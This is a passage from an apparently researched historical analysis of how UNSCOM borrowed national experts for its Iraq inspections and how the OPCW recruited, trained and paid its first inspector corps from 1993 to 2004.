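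Borrowing experts from governments let UNSCOM bring in rare skills only when it needed them. Braut-Hegghammer mentions construction engineers who helped inspectors reach archives in bombed buildings, and computer scientists who checked whether Iraqis had deleted files before an inspection.

In October 1991 Bob Cryer, a British member of parliament, asked how the UN chose its inspectors. Douglas Hogg, a Foreign Office minister, replied that Ekeus chose UNSCOM's inspectors and the head of the IAEA chose the agency's. As the government understood it, both looked primarily for professional expertise but also wanted "as broad a geographical representation as practicable." Ekeus later also ranked expertise ahead of geographical representation.

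### Who paid

Most experts worked under a UN Special Service Agreement. UNMOVIC explains that their governments paid their salaries, while UNSCOM paid for travel and a daily allowance. The arrangement also covered doctors, interpreters, radio technicians and photo analysts. Governments often sent specialists with the equipment they would operate, so accepting a country's detectors could also mean accepting its technicians.

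UNSCOM still needed cash but had no share of the regular UN budget. Ekeus recalled that he and the Secretary-General wanted UN members to share the cost, as they do for peacekeeping, but the United States refused. He began with a loan of a couple of million dollars from the Secretary-General, then travelled to Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Japan and Germany to ask for money. The United States released $60 million of frozen Iraqi funds over several years. Britain gave £1 million in the 1991 financial year for practical support.

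Ekeus's fundraising affected hiring. He said he once signed about ten six-month contracts when UNSCOM had enough money for two months. In October 1996 he warned the Security Council that UNSCOM would have to start closing down its work in Iraq in January unless income from Iraqi oil sales arrived. Although its inspectors were cheap, UNSCOM's funding was insecure because someone still had to pay for its flights, offices and permanent core staff.

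He came to see an advantage in this hardship. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that UN money would have brought conditions about structure, types of staff and geographical distribution, and that raising the money himself kept him free of them. His independence also had drawbacks in New York, where the UN's lawyers declined to lend him a senior colleague and UNSCOM had to pay rent for its rooms.

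### One team: UNSCOM 13

GulfLINK's *Explosive Ordnance Disposal Report* (1997) describes, from the lender's side, how and after what delays members of an American bomb-disposal unit joined a mission to look for long-range missiles in September 1991. The unit wrote the papers, and the Defense Department later put them on GulfLINK, its website of declassified Gulf War records.

On 31 July the US Air Force received a request for four bomb-disposal specialists to cover three inspections between 1 September and 6 October. It came through the On-Site Inspection Agency, the American body that carried out inspections under arms-control treaties. Each person needed a full medical examination, vaccinations against plague, cholera and anthrax, a passport and a UN certificate identifying the holder as an expert on mission. The Air Force picked four people and six alternates. Their role would be "passive",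 meaning they were to spot dangerous munitions and keep the team away from them.

Four of the unit's staff visited UNSCOM's Bahrain office on 20 August to collect schedules and meet Tom Brock, the team's American chief. On 30 August they learned that Brock had replaced one of the Americans, who had a medical problem, with a British specialist. According to the account on GulfLINK, Brock passed over the six alternates because the Briton had already been on an inspection and held a UN certificate, which none of the Americans had yet received.

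The complete team met on 2 September in the conference room of a Holiday Inn. GulfLINK lists 16 members:

- seven missile experts: two American, two Soviet, one French, one German and one Italian
- four bomb-disposal specialists, three American and one British
- a doctor and a medic from New Zealand
- a Swedish photographer and a Palestinian translator
- the American chief

That evening the members received medical and financial briefings, along with UN hats and armbands. Brock explained how he intended to inspect and warned that Iraq was moving equipment to hide it. The next day a multinational group gave them maps, drawings, photographs and a detailed inspection plan. The rest of their time in Bahrain was mostly free so that they could get used to the heat.

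The team meant to leave on 5 September, but five Americans still lacked the certificates that gave them legal immunity in Iraq. The State Department would not let them travel without the certificates, which arrived at nine that evening. A German military aircraft took the team to Iraq the next morning.

The inspectors found useful evidence almost at once. At a barracks on 8 September, they discovered four missile transporters that Iraqis had cut in half and welded back together. They ordered Iraq to destroy the transporters again and returned the next day to check. But from 10 September Iraq refused to let UN helicopters fly, and the team could not start any more inspections. It left on 13 September after three days of fieldwork.

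The Air Force had people at an Iraqi site 38 days after it received the request. For a military unit, this was mostly a matter of orders and paperwork. The recorded conditions concerned health and documents, and UNSCOM let the Air Force choose the individuals until the late substitution. UNSCOM took longer to issue certificates than the Air Force took to find staff.

### A week of training and years of earlier experience

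UNSCOM 13 had two days of meetings and briefings before it left for Iraq. A second Air Force report on GulfLINK (1997) describes UNSCOM 18, a mission to inspect missiles and a giant gun that Iraq had tried to build. Its members assembled on 24 September and trained and prepared for six days, including two added by a delay over helicopters. By comparison, an IAEA inspector hired in the early 1980s took 15 weeks of courses in the first year.

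UNSCOM could make do with so little because it borrowed people who already knew the weapons. According to UNMOVIC, it recruited mainly from the national advisers at the chemical weapons talks in Geneva and from leading defence laboratories. It could also draw on experience from earlier inspections. UN experts had investigated chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq war between 1984 and 1988. Some governments had held practice inspections to prepare for the chemical weapons treaty, and others had inspected each other's forces under arms-control agreements. Colonel Englund, who led UNSCOM 18, came from the On-Site Inspection Agency.

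None of these people had done quite the same job before. No international body had inspected biological weapons or missiles, and the treaty on chemical weapons was still unfinished. UNSCOM had only general plans before its teams entered Iraq, so the first teams wrote detailed procedures as they worked, and later teams extended them.

Technical knowledge also did not prepare the inspectors for a government that was hiding things. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in an assessment of UNSCOM that most arms-control inspections start by assuming compliance. Ekeus, by contrast, held that Iraq had to prove its innocence. After an Iraqi general's defection in 1995 revealed how much Iraq had concealed, UNSCOM put more effort into questioning scientists and searching documents and computers. This work required investigative skills as much as knowledge of chemistry.

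The experts also had to do guard duty. In the summer of 1992 Iraq refused to let them into the Ministry of Agriculture in Baghdad, where UNSCOM suspected that Iraq was hiding documents. Inspectors watched the doors day and night from hot cars while demonstrators threatened them. Morale sank, and UNSCOM rotated people out to relieve them. Ekeus said they were "professional scientists, not security guards." He withdrew them after attackers came at them with knives, and the building was empty by the time inspectors entered it.

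### Numbers and nationalities

In 1992 and 1993 UNSCOM expanded its headquarters to include four or five experts for each of its three weapons areas, plus some nuclear specialists to plan joint work with the IAEA. Several thousand people served with UNSCOM over its seven years of inspections, but this approximate total does not separate inspectors from pilots, doctors and other support staff.

There is no complete count by nationality either. Six of the 16 members of UNSCOM 13 (38 per cent) were American, and the team included nine nationalities in all. British staff took part in 16 of the first 19 inspections. The Washington Institute, an American research organization, noted that the major Western countries supplied much of UNSCOM's personnel and money. Non-Americans also led teams. Nikita Smidovich, a Russian, headed an 11-member missile team, according to the Los Angeles Times' *11 U.N.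 Inspectors Heading to Iraq*. Horst Reeps, a German, headed a seven-member chemical team in April 1994, according to CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons.

UNSCOM paid attention to the balance of nationalities on its teams. In September 1991 it declined U.S. Air Force bomb-disposal staff for missions 15 and 16 because those teams already had so many Americans. UNSCOM could turn down a specialist because of nationality, even though Iraq had no right to reject individual inspectors.

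The mix of nationalities depended on which countries had the expertise. Ekeus told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that many countries had chemical weapons experts, because their armies had to defend against such weapons. Six or seven countries provided almost all the biological weapons experts. Only the five recognized nuclear powers had real knowledge of nuclear weapons design, and China would not lend anyone. Long-range missile experts came from the United States, Britain, France, Russia and Germany. Germany had inherited East Germany's Scud missiles and the officers who understood them.

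He added that even a country as advanced as Italy or Sweden had no missile experts to offer. But UNSCOM 13's list includes an Italian missile expert. He was speaking more than six years later, and the Italian may have known missiles other than Iraq's. His general point still holds, because five of the team's seven missile experts came from the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany.

### What borrowing cost

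UNSCOM risked exhausting a small group of experts. Ekeus said that someone in a national biological defence laboratory might agree to go to Iraq twice but could not keep going forever, and the laboratory had few people to send instead. A larger budget would not have helped much, because UNSCOM was short of qualified people whom governments would release.

Some governments had reasons not to lend experts. Specialists who work together every day begin to compare how their countries do things, and after a month or two they may give away secrets. Ekeus thought China refused for this reason. Countries with undeclared weapons programmes had a stronger reason, because lending an expert would have exposed the programme.

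Short tours also meant that inspectors took what they had learned home with them. Someone who had seen a site in September might be back at a laboratory by October, and the next team would have to rely on a written report. UNSCOM limited this loss mainly through its core group in New York, which planned missions and received the returning leaders. UNSCOM also built a database and, in the second half of 1991, created an Information Assessment Unit to combine inspection results with intelligence.

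Sending the same people again also helped. An Air Force sergeant named Hague served on both UNSCOM 13 and UNSCOM 18. During UNSCOM 13, his colleagues saw red clouds of nitric acid leaking from missile fuel tanks at a storage site. When he returned on 2 October, the leaks had stopped, and the bomb-disposal specialists confirmed that the tanks were empty. He already knew what the site had looked like before, which a new inspector would have had to look up in the files.

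Ekeus believed that UNSCOM eventually knew more about Iraq's weapons than any single intelligence agency did, though this took several years. This knowledge built up mostly among the few people who stayed, so the six-month contracts at headquarters put it at greater risk than the short missions did.

### The allegations of spying

An expert lent by a government can feel loyal to both that government and UNSCOM, and UNSCOM also depended on governments for secret information. In 1991 Ekeus wrote to many of them to ask what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and in the first round only the United States answered. He said much of the early material was selective and reflected what the supplying government wanted UNSCOM to look for. American U-2 aircraft photographed sites, and some member states set up a secure briefing facility in Bahrain. An Air Force author described UNSCOM 13's briefers as "mostly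 American" and declined to guess who employed them.

UNSCOM needed the intelligence it received, but Iraq and some journalists charged that governments were also using the inspections to collect secrets for themselves. Braut-Hegghammer records allegations in the American media that the CIA had "tapped" UNSCOM's information, and Iraqi complaints in 1997 and 1998 that inspectors were violating Iraq's national security.

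The most serious reports appeared after the inspectors had left Iraq in December 1998. In January 1999 the Boston Globe and the Washington Post, relying mainly on unnamed sources, reported that the United States had benefited from eavesdropping that UNSCOM carried out to discover how Iraq was hiding weapons. In March the Post, citing American officials and documents, reported that American agencies had also, without the commission's knowledge, hidden listening devices in equipment they installed for UNSCOM's remote cameras.

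Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus in 1997, denied that UNSCOM had spied for anyone. American officials replied that they had given UNSCOM technical help to find weapons, but denied working with it to undermine the Iraqi government. Neither denial rules out the March report, because Butler could not have known about devices that the Americans hid from him. The report is specific and plausible, but it rests largely on anonymous sources. It is also much narrower than the claim that UNSCOM as a whole was an intelligence operation.

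UNSCOM had tried to protect its information. It identified a company that had supplied Iraq only to that company's own government, and it refused to publish the names even when the US Congress wanted them. Such rules could not stop borrowed experts from going home and telling their employers what they had seen. The danger described in March 1999 lay in equipment that a government had supplied and maintained, so permanent staff would not have removed it. UNSCOM's successor made its inspectors UN employees, which addressed the problem of borrowed experts more directly than the problem of equipment.

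### Why UNSCOM was fast

Loans clearly saved time, because many of UNSCOM's experts already worked for armed forces or state laboratories, and a government could release them quickly and take them back afterwards. With only permanent staff, UNSCOM would have needed something like the 100 inspectors calculated above. By comparison, the IAEA took about a decade to add 80.

The IAEA's work in Iraq shows that an organization that already had inspectors could start at least as quickly as one that borrowed them. The IAEA had been visiting Iraq's declared reactors for years, and its first inspection there in 1991 came before UNSCOM's. Its special team for Iraq included both existing staff and outsiders, and it still needed outside specialists in nuclear weapons.

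Legal authority saved time for both, because the Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and its decisions under that chapter bind every member without ratification. UNSCOM began its first mission just over two months after the resolution. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows two months just for settling a first list of inspectors. If Iraq had been able to refuse individual inspectors, UNSCOM could have lost weeks even with the same borrowed experts.

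Iraq accepted these terms because it had lost a war, could not sell oil freely until it disarmed, and risked another attack if it broke the ceasefire. Even so, it obstructed inspectors whenever it thought it could, and outside pressure secured access that no recruitment method could have. UNSCOM 13 had its experts in place but spent its last four days unable to start an inspection. The helicopters flew only after further pressure, in time for UNSCOM 18. In January 1993 Iraq again blocked UNSCOM's flights, and it gave way the day after an American-led air attack.

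Some of the preparation had also begun early. Richard Clarke, then an American official, wrote in memoirs quoted by the wiki SourceWatch that after the war he developed plans for a base in Bahrain, allied equipment, and experts from the United States and Britain. He had an interest in claiming credit, but UNSCOM resembled his description.

Comparing weapons areas gives some idea of how much the supply of experts mattered, because UNSCOM had the same powers, opponent and system of loans in each. Iraq denied having any nuclear or biological weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered most of the nuclear programme early, with the help of IAEA staff, specialists from the nuclear powers and good intelligence, but did not identify the full biological programme until 1994 and 1995. The shortage of biological experts probably contributed to the delay. The comparison is imperfect, however, because uranium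 enrichment needs large, distinctive machines, while growing germs for weapons can use much of the same equipment as making vaccines or beer.

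## The OPCW from 1993 to 2004: a training course begun before the treaty took effect

Unlike UNSCOM, which borrowed experts for one mission at a time, the OPCW needed a permanent corps of inspectors. It had to send member states the names of its first inspectors within 30 days of the Chemical Weapons Convention taking effect, but for almost four years nobody knew the date. The officials preparing the organization began a 20-week course on 12 January 1997, 107 days before the treaty took effect, and the OPCW announced its first 114 appointments on 23 May. To have inspectors ready in time, the officials paid to train people whom the OPCW might never have had the right to hire, and they relied on governments for most of the teaching.

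### Planning for an unknown date

The convention opened for signature in Paris on 13 January 1993. The signatories created a Preparatory Commission, which adopted its first budget a month later. Ian Kenyon, who had been a member of the British delegation at the Geneva negotiations, ran its staff in The Hague. Moss (2001), in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with Kenyon, explains that an earlier plan would have delayed the commission until 35 states had ratified the convention. Reaching that number took another two years.

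The treaty was to take effect 180 days after the 65th ratification, but no sooner than two years after it opened for signature. The earliest possible date was therefore 13 January 1995, and Kenyon planned for it. According to the OPCW's *Index of Official Documents of the Preparatory Commission*, he assumed in December 1993 that the first inspectors' course would begin in mid-August 1994. A 20-week course starting then would have ended in the first days of January 1995.

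If the commission had kept to that plan, its first trainees would have finished more than two years before they had anything to inspect. It could have paid them to wait, or sent them home and risked losing them. Paying them would have been difficult, because in July 1994 nearly half the commission's members had still not paid their 1993 contributions.

Starting too late was also risky. States had to declare their chemical weapons within 30 days of the treaty taking effect and close their production plants within 90, according to SIPRI's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). Without inspectors, the OPCW could not have checked the declarations or the closures.

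Sergei Batsanov, the commission's director for external relations, suggested fixing the date in advance by having states that were ready to ratify say so, but hold back their formal documents until an agreed day. The plan was never carried out. Moss thinks a delay would have dismayed the treaty's supporters and given its opponents in the US Senate more time to organize. It would also have held up contributions that the commission was already struggling to collect.

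The commission could still do work that would not go out of date. In December 1993 it adopted a three-module training course, rules for sharing the cost with host governments, and the terms of the contract it would offer candidates before they began training. India offered to test the first module on 20 people at a defence laboratory in Gwalior in early 1995. In January 1996 the commission's experts agreed on three-year contracts for OPCW staff and approved a letter of appointment and a secrecy agreement for trainees.

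Applications were harder to keep current. By March 1995 the secretariat had screened 1,413 of them, and 49 per cent did not meet the basic requirements in the vacancy notices. That left about 720 possible candidates for a course that was still almost two years away. In June 1996 Kenyon reported on only 342 applications, of which the secretariat had rejected 244 as underqualified and was still considering 98. The much smaller total suggests that the secretariat had begun a new round, probably after its March 1996 recruitment notice.

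The commission also needed experts for its own staff and hired some of them from national delegations. This left the delegations with fewer people who could chair the expert groups that were writing the inspection procedures, so the secretariat had to do more of that work.

### From the 65th ratification to the first appointments

In August 1996 Kenyon sent member states a note on the start of inspector training, and in September he changed the proposed date twice. In October Hungary became the 65th state to ratify the treaty. The treaty took effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997, which puts Hungary's ratification on 31 October.

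| Date | Event | Days after the 65th ratification |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1996 | Hungary ratifies | 0 |
| 6 November | Kenyon circulates the arrangements for training | 6 |
| 13 December | Kenyon circulates the final distribution of trainees | 43 |
| 12 January 1997 | The course begins | 73 |
| 29 April | The treaty takes effect | 180 |
| 23 May | The OPCW announces its first appointments | 204 |
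| 31 May | The course ends | 212 |
| Late June | The first inspectors are due to start work in the United States | about 240 |

A 20-week course had to begin by 10 December, only 40 days after Hungary's ratification, to finish before the treaty took effect. The list of trainees was not final until three days after that deadline. Even this schedule was possible only because the commission had already designed the course, arranged hosts and screened applicants. An organization that began recruiting on the day of the 65th ratification would have had little chance of training anyone in time.

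The course ended a month after the treaty took effect, but this probably delayed inspections very little, because the inspectors also had to be designated during that time. The OPCW had until 29 May to send out its list of inspectors. A state that acknowledged the list at once and used its full 30 days to object would have finished in late June, when the first inspectors were due in the United States.

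Other preparations were further behind. Member states held their first conference in May 1997, and *Setting Up the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (Kelle, 1997) describes a long dispute there over the list of equipment that inspectors could use. Without an approved list, a state could have rejected any instrument. India accepted a compromise only on the last day, 24 May, a week before the course ended. The conference left another 24 issues unresolved, including detailed procedures for checking weapons stores and for inspecting after an accusation, so the inspectors were being trained before the rules for their work were complete.

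### Twenty weeks of training

The commission's General Training Scheme had three parts. The index of the commission's documents gives the length of the first part, and the dates of two Russian courses help reconstruct the rest.

| Module | Probable dates in 1997 | Content | Hosts whose agreements name the module |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 January to 2 March (7 weeks) | Basic course for all trainees | Netherlands, France, India |
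| 2 | 3 March to 25 April (8 weeks) | Courses for each speciality | Russia, Switzerland, Netherlands |
| 3 | 28 April to 31 May (5 weeks) | Practice inspections at real sites | Italy, Romania, Czech Republic |

Module 1 gave chemists, engineers, soldiers and medical staff a common foundation. The Dutch agreed to teach 70 trainees at Woensdrecht air base, with room for 25 more, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1997). Others took the French and Indian courses. Future teammates therefore began their training in different countries, and the commission tried to keep the teaching consistent by checking and certifying each course in advance. All the courses were in English.

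In Module 2 the trainees separated by speciality. Russia taught the dismantling and destruction of chemical weapons in two consecutive four-week courses. Switzerland had been preparing since 1990, when it set up a group of experts on training future inspectors. It offered courses on how chemical plants make their products and how they order, store and ship them. One Dutch specialist course began with a week at the military hospital in Utrecht.

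In Module 3, the trainees carried out trial inspections. Earlier practice inspections by national governments had shown that skilled chemists could detect violations, but most trainees had never inspected someone else's plant.

The commission could not have taught all this itself, because its offices were temporary and it had no weapons or chemical plant. According to the OPCW's *Training of Group C Inspectors* (2004), only a few of the early recruits had any experience of chemical weapons or of how states produced them. The organization had to rely heavily on a few states that knew the weapons first-hand and on others with programmes for protecting their troops against them. Fourteen countries hosted parts of the first course. The six not in the table above were China, Finland, Germany, Japan, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. Moss also mentions courses in the United States, which is not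 on the OPCW's list.

Finding hosts for the training took years, and the commission's training experts reported shortages of places for Modules 2 and 3 in August 1994, October 1994 and March 1995. A basic course needs classrooms and lecturers, but the later modules needed weapons specialists or a working plant whose owner would let foreigners practise on it. In December 1993 the commission's members had asked the secretariat to approach international chemical associations for industrial sites. Cost was another difficulty, and in October 1994 the experts asked governments that charged for trainees' full board and lodging to reconsider.

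Because of these shortages, the experts discussed in 1994 and 1995 whether to trim the modules or excuse trainees who already knew the material. They decided against exemptions because they wanted the trainees to get used to working together, and wanted time to assess them and pick out future team leaders. A munitions expert with 20 years' experience therefore took the same seven-week basic course as everyone else.

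The course began before the commission had circulated its legal agreements with several host governments. It circulated those with France, India and the Netherlands on 18 February, more than a month after the first lessons, and those for the practice inspections in Romania and the Czech Republic on 12 May, when Module 3 had probably been running for two weeks. The governments may have signed the agreements earlier, but the first course still depended on hosts who were willing to prepare before every formality was complete.

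### Whom the OPCW could hire

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the OPCW's first Director-General during the May conference. In the OPCW's *Recruitment of Inspector Trainees for Training Group B* (1997), he reported that the first class, Training Group A, had 146 trainees. The OPCW could not employ 25 of them because they came from states that had not ratified the treaty. Of the other 121, Bustani appointed 110 as inspectors and four as inspection assistants, from 45 countries. The remaining seven continued their training on probation.

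The OPCW account of 2004 gives the class size as 148. Two people may have left early, or 148 may be the number invited. The account gives 20 May as the end date, which would make the course about 18 weeks long, but it also gives the length as 20 weeks. Bustani's end date of 31 May fits the 20-week length, but his note is dated 23 May and refers to the end of the course in the past tense.

Training 25 people from states outside the treaty was risky. If they cost as much as the next year's trainees, the commission spent about $1.2 million on them. Excluding them would also have been risky. Russia had the largest chemical arsenal to inspect and had not yet ratified, and a corps with no Russians would have lacked their expertise and their government's confidence.

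The gamble largely succeeded, as at least 14 of the 25 trainees who were ineligible in May 1997 were working as inspectors or assistants by January 1998. The OPCW had by then recruited 126 people from the first course, 122 inspectors and four assistants, according to an OPCW news report that lists their nationalities. Seven were Russian, six Iranian and one Pakistani, all from countries that were outside the treaty in May and ratified it later in 1997. At most 112 of the 126 therefore came from the 121 trainees who had been eligible from the start, so at least two of Bustani's first 114 appointees had left or never taken up their posts.

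Thirty-two trainees left before Module 3. Bustani explained that they had gone home to prepare for returning to The Hague and starting inspections in the United States in late June. He gave no details, but they probably had to leave their old jobs, find somewhere to live and settle their families. If Module 2 ended on 25 April, they had about two months. The United States needed inspectors early because it was destroying chemical weapons, and the OPCW based inspectors permanently at destruction plants.

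The other 114 trainees stayed for Module 3. Bustani also appointed 114 people, but they were a different group, and the matching number is a coincidence. The 32 who left were to be the first to inspect, yet they missed the practice inspections. The OPCW seems to have judged that specialists watching weapons burn at a known plant needed this practice less than colleagues who would visit unfamiliar factories. Their early departure also let the OPCW send them out before the rest of the class finished.

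### The terms of the job

Bustani attached vacancy notices for a second class, Training Group B, to his May note. The notices show whom the OPCW wanted to recruit and what it asked them to give up.

A chemical industry specialist needed a degree in chemistry or chemical engineering and at least six years of hands-on plant experience for grade P-3, or ten for P-4. As a rule, P-4 inspectors carried out the required tasks and P-3 inspectors assisted them. Time spent in sales, business management or government administration of the industry did not count as plant experience. The OPCW did not want academics, because it needed people who knew how factories work. According to Moss, hiring them would also have deprived small countries' universities of scarce teachers.

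Munitions specialists needed a rarer combination of qualifications: a science or engineering degree, training at a chemical defence school or equivalent experience, at least six years' work with explosives and munitions, and experience handling chemical warfare agents. Paramedics needed two years' experience, preferably in several countries.

The checks on candidates were spread among several parties:

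- The candidate's government had to confirm his or her citizenship.
- Applicants had to provide any information relevant to their suitability, or let the secretariat collect it.
- Secretariat staff interviewed everyone on the shortlist.
- Doctors checked that candidates were fit for inspection work, and most had to qualify to work in protective suits. Nobody over 55 could apply, and those aged 50 to 55 had to take an additional fitness test.
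- Inspectors had to sign a secrecy agreement as a condition of their contract.

Only citizens of states that had ratified the convention before training began could join Group B, a stricter rule than before. The treaty was now in force and Russia, Iran and Pakistan were about to join, so the OPCW had less reason to risk again training people whose states might not ratify.

The OPCW paid trainees a stipend of about 57 per cent of what they would earn as inspectors. It set the stipend at 75 per cent of the basic salary for a person without dependants, or $2,526 a month at P-3 and $3,001 at P-4. Trainees received no post adjustment, the UN system's cost-of-living supplement, which was then almost a third of basic pay. They did receive a daily allowance and three weeks' extra stipend for relocation.

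The course also did not guarantee a job. The notice offered successful trainees a fixed-term contract but let the Director-General decline to fill the post. An engineer with ten years' experience had to leave work for almost five months, at reduced pay, for the chance of a contract that would last only a few years. However, Joris Voorhoeve, the Dutch defence minister, told Group B that the OPCW had eventually selected almost everyone from the first course.

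### Pay compared with industry

In May 1997, a P-4 inspector with dependants earned $68,005 a year, of which $51,597 was salary and $16,408 was post adjustment. A P-4 inspector without dependants earned $63,289. At P-3, inspectors earned $57,104 with dependants and $53,272 without. A March 1996 recruitment notice, quoted by Moss, had listed pay of $55,000 to $77,000. The figures may differ because post adjustment changed from month to month, and the notice may have included a higher grade.

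These sums were free of income tax, provided that the inspector's own government respected the exemption. Moss reports that the commission had to work to make sure governments did. To compare the pay with a company's offer, an applicant would have had to convert it into a taxable salary:

Equivalent taxable salary = tax-free pay ÷ (1 − average tax rate)

For an engineer who paid 20 per cent of income in tax, $68,005 was worth a salary of about $85,000 before tax, rising to about $97,000 at 30 per cent and about $113,000 at 40 per cent. Inspectors could also receive a rental subsidy, a grant for their children's education, paid home leave every two years and a daily allowance in the field. But they had to live in The Hague, travel for long periods, work at weekends and accept that their contract would end.

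Whether industry paid more than the OPCW depended on where the engineer worked. The OPCW paid Swiss and Indian inspectors on the same scale, although chemical companies in the two countries paid very different wages. A proper comparison would need the 1997 salaries of plant engineers with ten years' experience in each country. Moss considers the funding "comparatively generous" for recruits from small states. The first group included 13 people from India, three from Germany, and two each from Switzerland and Japan. These numbers are consistent with the salary attracting engineers from poorer countries more strongly, but governments' interest in the treaty and the rule on geographical distribution also affected who was chosen.

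The commission had worried about pay from the beginning. In November 1993 its experts considered financial incentives to retain qualified professionals. The following month its members kept the existing benefits and asked Kenyon to find out whether he would have trouble recruiting and keeping staff. By 1995 they were more concerned with saving money.

The pay seems to have been high enough to attract chemical engineers, judging by applications, which are the best available evidence. In May 1997 the OPCW had more candidates from the chemical industry than it could use. The best engineers may still have stayed away, but the OPCW could fill its chemical engineering posts at UN rates, while it was short of a different kind of specialist.

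### The second group and the shortage of munitions specialists

Bustani asked for at least 90 more trainees. His May note shows how many candidates the secretariat already had.

| Speciality | Trainees needed | Shortlisted or in reserve | About to be interviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons and munitions | 40 | 9 | 13 |
| Chemical industry | 39 | 48 | 22 |
| Paramedics | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor | 1 | not given | not given |

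The note describes the people awaiting interview as "some 30", although the two figures add up to 35.

Even if every munitions candidate had passed, the OPCW would have filled only 22 of 40 places. Few people outside armies and weapons laboratories had handled chemical warfare agents, and many of those with this experience lacked a degree, good English or the right nationality. Higher pay might have attracted a few more candidates but could not have created new specialists quickly. The secretariat was also checking whether people it had shortlisted in 1996 still wanted the job.

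Bustani warned that recruitment took a long time and asked governments to circulate the vacancy notices. Applications closed on 15 July 1997, and training was to start in January. By then the OPCW had received over 1,500 applications, so about one applicant in 19 won a place. It is unclear how many places went to munitions specialists.

Official figures for the size of the second class also differ. Both speakers at the opening ceremony said it had 80 members (Voorhoeve and Bustani, 1998, *Opening Ceremony for the Inauguration of OPCW Training Group B*). The OPCW news report of the ceremony gives 79, which matches the total in its list of nationalities. *The Future BTWC Organisation* (Feakes, 1999), by a researcher who had spent 16 months in the OPCW's secretariat, gives 81, and the OPCW's 2004 account gives 82. Late arrivals could explain the differences. All four figures are below the 90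 that Bustani had requested.

The class included people of 37 nationalities. Ten were American, twice the number of Americans in the whole existing corps. The course ran from 12 January to 29 May 1998, or 20 working weeks, though the 2004 account gives the length as 21. It began with training in the Netherlands, and the trainees later practised at sites in China, Italy, Romania and Spain.

Feakes puts the cost of the course in the 1998 budget at 8.4 million guilders (about $4.2 million) and the average cost of training one inspector at 97,560 guilders (almost $49,000). At that average, the budget figure would cover 86 people, so it may have allowed for a larger class. Training one inspector cost about as much as nine months of a P-4's pay. If the inspector served only one three-year contract, training added almost a quarter to the salary cost.

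### Training in politics and confidentiality

By January 1998 the OPCW had completed 134 inspections in at least 22 countries, and its inspectors had found that technical skill was not enough. Some inspections had been difficult because the inspectors and the host country interpreted the treaty differently. Bustani told the second class that their training would therefore cover the political side of the job and that they would receive regular political briefings once they became inspectors.

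He wanted inspectors to be courteous, to keep their tempers when tired and to remember that a harmless remark in one country could cause offence in another. He said routine inspections were a chance for states to show that they were complying, "not a search for the guilty". UNSCOM's inspectors had worked on the opposite assumption, since Iraq had to prove its innocence. So an inspector who had done well there might have had to unlearn some habits before visiting a chemical company in a country that had joined the treaty voluntarily.

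Bustani did not want inspectors to ignore problems, and he told them to ask for clarification where they needed it. The balance was difficult to teach, because too much suspicion could lose a government's cooperation and too much politeness could lead an inspector to miss a violation. The number of completed inspections and the compliments Bustani received from inspected states show that the first class had kept governments' cooperation, but they cannot show whether it had been too polite to catch violations.

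He also stressed confidentiality, in private life as well as at work. Between April 1997 and October 1998 states sent the secretariat 24,357 pages of declarations and related material and marked 93 per cent of them as classified, according to Feakes. Inspectors could see confidential information only if they needed it for their work.

With the second class in service, the OPCW had 209 inspectors in 1998, two short of its target of 211. The 82 trainees in that class and the 126 inspectors already employed add up to 208, so the OPCW must have hired nearly everyone from the second course too. It had selected people mainly before training. The 20-week course prepared them for the work and gave the OPCW a chance to reject the few who were unsuitable.

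Feakes reports that the OPCW had to obtain 20,000 visas from 87 member states so that its inspectors could travel. One visa for each of the 209 inspectors in each country would come to about 18,000. Most inspectors also carried a UN travel document, which the commission had spent much of 1996 and early 1997 negotiating for. The UN agreed to print documents with twice the normal number of pages to fit the visas, but it insisted on issuing each one from its Geneva office, a procedure Moss calls slow and cumbersome. The OPCW also employed 21 people in round-the-clock shifts to plan inspectors' journeys and equipment.

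### The third group and the tenure limit

By 2004 the great majority of inspectors still came from the first two classes. Some members of those classes had left for ordinary reasons, and in 2003 the OPCW began to apply a tenure limit. Member states had planned on fixed-term contracts since 1996, and Bustani had often had to remind delegations that the organization did not offer a career for life.

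The OPCW had hired about 200 people in little more than a year, so if all of them had faced the same limit on length of service, they would have left at almost the same time. It spread the departures out, partly through what it called "managed attrition", and expected to need about 40 new inspectors in 2004. If the corps was still close to its 1998 size, that was almost a fifth of it. At that rate, inspectors would serve for about five years on average.

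The OPCW split the 40 into two intakes. The first, Group C, had 20 people from 20 countries. Their training differed from the earlier groups' training in almost every respect.

| | Group A, 1997 | Group B, 1998 | First intake of Group C, 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 146 or 148 | 79 to 82 | 20 |
| Length of course | 20 weeks | 20 or 21 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Status during the course | Trainees | Trainees on a stipend | Staff on three-year contracts |
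| Main teachers | Member states | Member states | OPCW staff |
| Experienced OPCW inspectors to learn from | None | Up to 126, with months of experience | Most of the corps |

Money was the main reason for the change. Before mid-2003 the OPCW's inspectorate had planned 10 to 14 weeks of training, perhaps including two to four weeks in member states. Member states then refused any extra money for training. They also decided that recruits should join the staff at once, which saved paying for a daily allowance and a return journey home for each trainee. The OPCW could no longer see how people performed in training before hiring them, but almost everyone had passed the earlier courses.

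The first four of the seven weeks covered the treaty, the organization, chemical weapons, inspection procedures and equipment. The recruits then took a three-day American safety course, which US law required for anyone inspecting a weapons destruction plant there, and five days of field training in protective equipment and decontamination. Six days of training in each speciality followed. The course ended with four days at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, where the recruits learned to treat and evacuate casualties and to run radio communications. They took written and practical tests during the course.

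The inspectorate did about 80 per cent of the work. About 100 staff members spent 570 working days developing the course on top of their usual jobs, or more than 28 days for each recruit. They gave 175 lectures and handed each recruit 5,000 pages of material. The course cost the training budget little, partly because the inspectors who wrote it did much of the preparation outside working hours.

All 20 recruits passed and received certificates on 2 April 2004, and the first of them went on an inspection soon afterwards. The programme's organizers at the OPCW judged it a success within three months of the ceremony, but they had not compared Group C's fieldwork with that of inspectors who had taken the longer course.

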